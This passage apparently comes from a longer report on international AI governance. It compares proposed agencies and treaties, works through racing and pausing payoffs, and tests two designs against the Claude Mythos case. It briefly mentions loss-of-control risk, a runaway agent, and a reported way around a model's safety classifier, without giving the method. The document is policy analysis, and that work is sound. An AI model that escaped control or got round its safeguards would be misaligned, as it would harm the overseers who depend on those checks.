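The best-known early proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether labs met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Each country would still decide what an AI may say.

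Guterres said the next month that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one. Belfield writes that the Pope also supported such an agency that year, and that critics attacked the idea before anyone had worked out a detailed version. In 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had convened decided not to recommend an agency yet, though it thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

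OpenAI returned to the subject several times in 2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should eventually coordinate the leading AI projects and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not specify the organisation's members, powers or penalties. Three weeks later, Altman proposed a US-led forum in the *Financial Times*, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules.

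In September, Altman asked the Security Council for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents. Neither request requires an authority that could restrict a lab's models, whereas OpenAI's 2023 proposal did. But OpenAI accepted in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI now endorses stronger limits while saying less about who would enforce them.

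Amodei asked the Council for systems that would let governments assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI. Earlier that month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for international red lines on AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

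Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in TIME that the world has governed global risks before. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and former UN human rights chief. Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants around the world.

In Barbados on 23 November 2026, shortly before the end of his ten years in office, Guterres repeated his call for an agency. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. A new Secretary-General could press for an agency or drop the idea but, like Guterres, would need the member states to create one.

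### What the main designs would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, separates four jobs that people often assign to a single agency. A commission of experts would assess the risks, much as the UN's scientific panel now does. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership between governments and companies would develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. Finally, a joint safety project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models.

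Separating these jobs helps because they can conflict. An organisation that spreads advanced AI could spread the capabilities its inspectors are trying to contain. Experts who assess risks may find it harder to stay independent if their findings automatically trigger restrictions.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out a version of the governance organisation, an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Aviation already has a similar system, in which international auditors check how well a government supervises its airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a country with poor supervision.

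Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Both rules could be conditions of certification, so a country that broke them would lose its certificate. The scheme covers only civilian AI, which would make it easier for governments to accept but would leave military projects outside its rules.

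Belfield proposes two institutions analogous to the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they complied with the agency's standards. Comparing an AI agency to the IAEA alone leaves out the role of the treaty. IAEA inspectors have a right to enter most countries because those countries joined the NPT, and countries would also need a reason to accept AI inspectors.

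The agency would inspect projects and data centres, whereas the auditors proposed by Trager and colleagues would examine governments. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree. National regulators would do most of the testing in either scheme, and the international body would check that no country was undercutting the others.

Belfield assumes that more computing power will continue to drive AI progress, and accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if progress depended more on better algorithms. According to Kaplan, this shift had happened by 2026. Denying a country advanced chips would still limit how many AI agents it could run and how many experiments its researchers could do, but it would be less effective at preventing the country from gaining a particular capability.

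In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far stricter proposal. MIRI, a Californian group, believes that superintelligence built with present methods is likely to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and prohibit some research into better algorithms.

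The upper limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about three days. The treaty would therefore also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so it would be hard to break the ban with a cluster too small to require registration.

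Under the draft treaty, countries could keep using existing AI models. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, if those failed, with sabotage or force. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

A joint laboratory would let work on advanced AI continue in one place. People who propose one often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954. But CERN publishes its results and has no monopoly on physics. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes something much more restrictive. Their consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a ban on building advanced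 AI anywhere else.

Belfield prefers a joint project run by the United States, its allies and companies. It would start as a pilot and gradually absorb competing projects, and its members would seek agreements with adversaries only in the last of five phases. The project could end the race among American labs, but China might see it as an escalation of the race between the two countries.

| Design | Members | What it regulates | Powers | Reason to join | Penalty for refusal |
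|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Not specified | Projects above a threshold | Inspect, audit, test and restrict deployment | Not specified | Not specified |
| International AI Organization | Countries | Governments' oversight of civilian AI | Audit and certify countries | Trade with other members | Loss of trade in goods involving AI, and perhaps in chips |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Countries, starting from existing safety institutes | Large training runs and data centres | Set standards, monitor and eventually inspect | Advanced chips and shared benefits | No imports of advanced chips |
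| MIRI's draft treaty | Coalition led by the US and China | Training runs, chips and some research | Ban large runs, monitor smaller ones and track chips | Protection from other countries' superintelligence | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage or force |
| MAGIC | Countries that sign | All advanced AI development | Sole right to build advanced AI | A share of the benefits | Members enforce the ban on outsiders |
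| Altman's forum (2026) | Countries and companies, led by the US | Labs' safety practices | Set standards and analyse risks | Access to the technology | Loss of that access |

The designs with the clearest penalties depend on chips or trade. This gives them considerable influence over countries that buy AI from abroad, but much less over the United States, whose companies design the best chips and train the best models.

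### How an agency could change the race

An agency might slow a race just by giving each country accurate information about the other. In the trust dilemma calculated earlier from Roussel and colleagues' formula, where losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good, each country wants to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. If a country thinks the other will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 0.50p − 0.31(1 − p) and racing is worth 0.20p − 0.18(1 − p). Pausing is better when p is above about 0.30.

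Inspectors would therefore not need to be infallible. A government that saw a 20% chance of its rival holding back would race, but if a credible report raised that estimate to 40%, pausing would be the better choice. Other payoffs would change the threshold, and a government would probably want to be more than 40% confident before relying on a rival's restraint for its security.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the same formula, where losing control is only as bad as a safe win is good, a country that knows its rival will pause still gains 7% of the value of a safe win by racing. An agency could remove that temptation by offering members benefits worth more than this gain and withdrawing them from any country that raced, which would turn the game into a trust dilemma. To make pausing the best choice even against a rival that raced, the benefits would have to exceed 22% of the value of a safe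 win.

No agency is likely to have that much to offer the United States. If American leaders believe superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, even 7% of its value is more than most countries could offer. China might gain more from a bargain because it is short of advanced chips, but the United States would have to give up the export controls it uses to preserve its lead. Access to benefits is therefore more likely to attract countries outside the race than to restrain the two leaders.

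An agency could also change why labs withhold models. When a lab keeps a powerful model internal, foreign governments now have to guess how far ahead it is. Confidential reports to inspectors could reassure those governments that the lab was keeping to an agreed limit, without forcing it to release the model or expose it to distillation. This may help because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to sustain pacing when a rival cannot hide its progress for long.

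Reporting a dangerous capability is harder, because learning that it is possible can encourage competitors to pursue it. The agency could share what defenders need, such as the flaws a model has found, while keeping the method secret. It would also have to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic could leave Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, but an international body with Chinese members could hardly do the same.

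A lab that admits to an accident may lose customers to a competitor that keeps quiet. If every lab had to report the same kinds of accident, honesty would be less of a disadvantage. Xinhua reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, its head, Clément Delangue, asked the Council for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what AI agents did.

Shared access could also reduce the demand for open weights. A country without a frontier lab may choose an open-weight model because no foreign company can switch it off. It might accept a hosted model instead if an agency guaranteed continued access, but the guarantee would have to hold even during a dispute with the government of the country where the model runs.

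### Whether governments would agree in time

Critics argue that governments founded the IAEA because they agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but that they have no such agreement about AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. He expects testing by government institutes to replace speculation with independent evidence.

Testing has since produced a lot of evidence, at least about cyberattacks, but it has not changed Washington's position. Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The article also reports that 128 of the 194 countries and other speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from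 five four years earlier. Most of the world now treats AI as important, but many of those speakers were worried about access or jobs, and a treaty on frontier AI needs agreement from the United States and China above all.

China is more open to the idea in principle. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. But Beijing has not said that it would admit inspectors to its labs, and it risks little by supporting oversight while the United States rejects it.

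Even willing governments might act too slowly. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, who said the UN can review its AI panel and Global Dialogue, and perhaps give them more power, only in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a resolution at any time, but Oweke calls winning over the US government "an extremely uphill task".

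To address slowness, Belfield proposes an agency that would start small and grow in five phases. Government institutes would first test new models, and then share their methods through a network. Countries would next develop common standards at the AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. By December 2026 the first two phases were under way and had produced useful testing, though without China. The summits had turned away from safety, and nobody had begun the international monitoring or inspections that would reassure a rival.

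A crisis can quickly make radical proposals respectable. In a 2021 study that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe found that the atomic bomb had this effect for a few years after 1944, including on proposals to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control. None of the proposals succeeded. The attack on Hugging Face may have opened a similar period for AI. That is a reason to have a detailed design for an agency ready, but the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect governments to adopt it.

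### Who would have to obey

The United States and China might support inspections for everyone else but exempt themselves, much as the NPT requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The OPCW is a better precedent on this point because it applies the same rules to every member, and the United States, Russia and China all accept its inspections of their chemical industries. But most of those governments had decided that chemical weapons were of limited military use, and they may not think the same of advanced AI.

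MIRI's treaty would bind its two leading members as tightly as anyone else. The other designs leave more room for exceptions. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI, and Belfield's chip agreement builds on export controls that the United States already runs with its allies. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' warning that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Beijing would probably see a chip agreement as unfair unless it could buy chips on the same terms as American allies and help write the standards.

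Another objection is that governments signed the nuclear treaties, but companies build frontier AI. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their host governments can slow the race. Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

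Private ownership of AI labs is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because labs still have to obey the governments of the countries where they work. The US government showed in June that it could take a model offline within hours. Belfield points out that an agency would need to watch only five to ten large companies. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A company could move some work abroad, but it could not easily move its chip suppliers or the power stations that serve its data centres.

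Because labs depend on their host governments, an agency would also gain little from a direct agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic if the US government opposed it. A lab cannot let foreign inspectors see secret work for the Pentagon without the government's permission.

### What could go wrong if an agency worked

Inspectors who learn enough about a lab to judge it may also learn things that would help its competitors. Belfield describes a way to limit this risk by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run could not answer in time, so the auditor would learn whether it was in use but not what it was doing. This might reveal a hidden run, but inspectors would need to see far more to tell whether a model was safe.

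Governments could also choose which inspectors they admit. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, a state can reject individual inspectors, which protects it from suspected spies but can weaken inspections if it rejects the best ones. According to Hatz, Ding (2024) found that American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety required the most trust when the technology was complex, because each side then risked revealing more. AI labs are at least as complex as the nuclear safety systems in those cases, so protecting secrets remains one of the better reasons for governments to refuse inspections.

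An agency might also protect the leading companies from competition. Large labs can afford audits and licences more easily than start-ups can, and chip rules could stop new developers from growing. According to Stanciuc, Altman told the Council that standards should not entrench incumbents and should suit both open and closed developers. Belfield's compute threshold would exempt small companies, since it covers only the largest training runs.

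That protection would shrink if the agency had to keep lowering the threshold to make up for better algorithms. Delangue instead proposed to the Council that there be more open-source AI, so that a few companies and countries do not hold all the power. That would help new companies compete, but it would also put more capable models beyond any agency's control.

A joint laboratory concentrates power by design. If MAGIC were the only builder of advanced AI, a government or faction that captured it would face no competitor. MAGIC's members could divide control, require several countries to approve each important decision and publish its rules. These safeguards would make capture harder but would also slow decisions. A member could also steal the laboratory's best model and leave, which would restart the race with that member in the lead.

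An inspectorate does not need to own any models, so it poses less of this danger. It could still misuse its power to stop a country's AI projects, especially if that country had few allies on the inspectorate's governing board. An appeals process would help protect against unfair decisions, but it would also give more time to a country that was cheating.

### Alternatives to a new institution

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that dialogue among governments should rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Kozyulin, the Russian researcher who doubts that an IAEA for AI is possible, told Lenta.ru that a ban was practically impossible to verify because advanced work is kept secret, AI has a large number of users, and people can build it into many systems.

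Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Stokel-Walker that countries should do whatever they can at home, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This division of labour would avoid many disputes about sovereignty and produce results sooner, since a country can pass a law without waiting for the others.

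National rules can make a lab more careful, but a rival government still cannot be sure that it is safe to slow down. A law can also change after an election. Countries could reduce this uncertainty by publishing their audits or inviting foreign observers. If many did so, they would in effect be building part of an international agency.

The Trump administration prefers partnerships among friendly countries. In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" with other free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted them to contribute to future breakthroughs instead of trying to build every part of the technology at home. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the administration's wider aim as setting standards by spreading American technology. If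 other countries build on American chips and models, they will tend to adopt American rules too.

OpenAI also wants American leadership, but with more emphasis on safety. It called for a US-led coalition two days before Altman addressed the Council (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Countries that already cooperate could agree on tests quickly, and the coalition would cover most of the companies at the frontier. It could also withhold its best models from countries that did not follow its rules.

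Such a coalition would do little about the US-China rivalry unless it later admitted China or negotiated with it. Chinese labs trail by only a few months, so a coalition that slowed down alone would soon have to choose between speeding up and being overtaken, as a single lab does now. If it did not slow down, it might reduce accidents among its members but also make Beijing more anxious about falling behind.

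Talks without a permanent institution are the easiest alternative to set up, and the only one that the United States and China are both pursuing. The two governments can use them to address a narrow problem, such as how to warn each other about a runaway agent, before they agree on anything larger. Talks also stop easily, as the ones in Geneva did. A permanent staff would keep working through a change of government, though it could not force two hostile governments to listen.

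These approaches are compatible. Trager and colleagues' agency would depend on national regulators, and Belfield's would grow out of a coalition of allies. The Center on International Cooperation likewise thinks coalitions and the US-China agreement might eventually come together in the UN's processes. A coalition could build the tests and train the inspectors, then open both to China. That would work best if Chinese specialists helped choose the tests from the start, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a system it had not seen being built.

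### How two designs would have handled Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case for these designs because it was a commercial model with a dangerous skill that its developer had chosen to restrict. Suppose Belfield's agency had been running by early 2026, with the United States and China as members.

Under Belfield's scheme, Anthropic would have had to notify the US government before training Mythos if the run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that level, so this check might have missed Mythos. But regulators would also test smaller models before release. CAISI would have examined Mythos by the agency's standard methods and discovered how good it was at finding flaws in software. It could then have asked for more tests or approved a release to selected defenders, which is what Anthropic chose anyway.

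National institutes would have shared at least some results, so Chinese officials might have heard of the danger before Anthropic's public announcement. They could then have prepared their banks and power companies for similar models. But they could also have told Chinese labs what to aim for, so the US government would probably have tried to limit the report to a general warning.

The agency would have been more useful in June, when Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Testers could have checked whether the technique gave attackers anything that older models did not. Anthropic later found that it did not, at least in the one attack the report demonstrated. With an agreed test and threshold, the company might have repaired its classifier while Fable stayed online. Instead, the two models were offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp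 Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Belfield's chip agreement would not have stopped the US government from cutting off foreign users, because it controls who may import chips, not who may use a model. Foreign customers would have needed a separate guarantee under the agency's mandate to share benefits. The US government might have insisted on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave for the order in June.

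The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would have checked whether the United States had adequate rules for models like Mythos and whether officials enforced them, without examining Mythos itself. If the international standard required compulsory testing before release, its auditors would have found American rules inadequate, because testing in the United States was voluntary. They would have reached the same finding even if Anthropic had handled Mythos perfectly.

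The United States would then have lost its certificate, and certified countries would have had to stop importing American goods that relied on AI. They might also have had to withhold chip-making equipment, including the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips. This penalty would have been far stronger than any the IAEA can impose, but it would also have hurt the countries imposing it, many of which rely on American AI and military protection. If they had refused to enforce the rule, they would have put their own certificates at risk, and the organisation would have had to choose between expelling most of its members and ignoring the violation.
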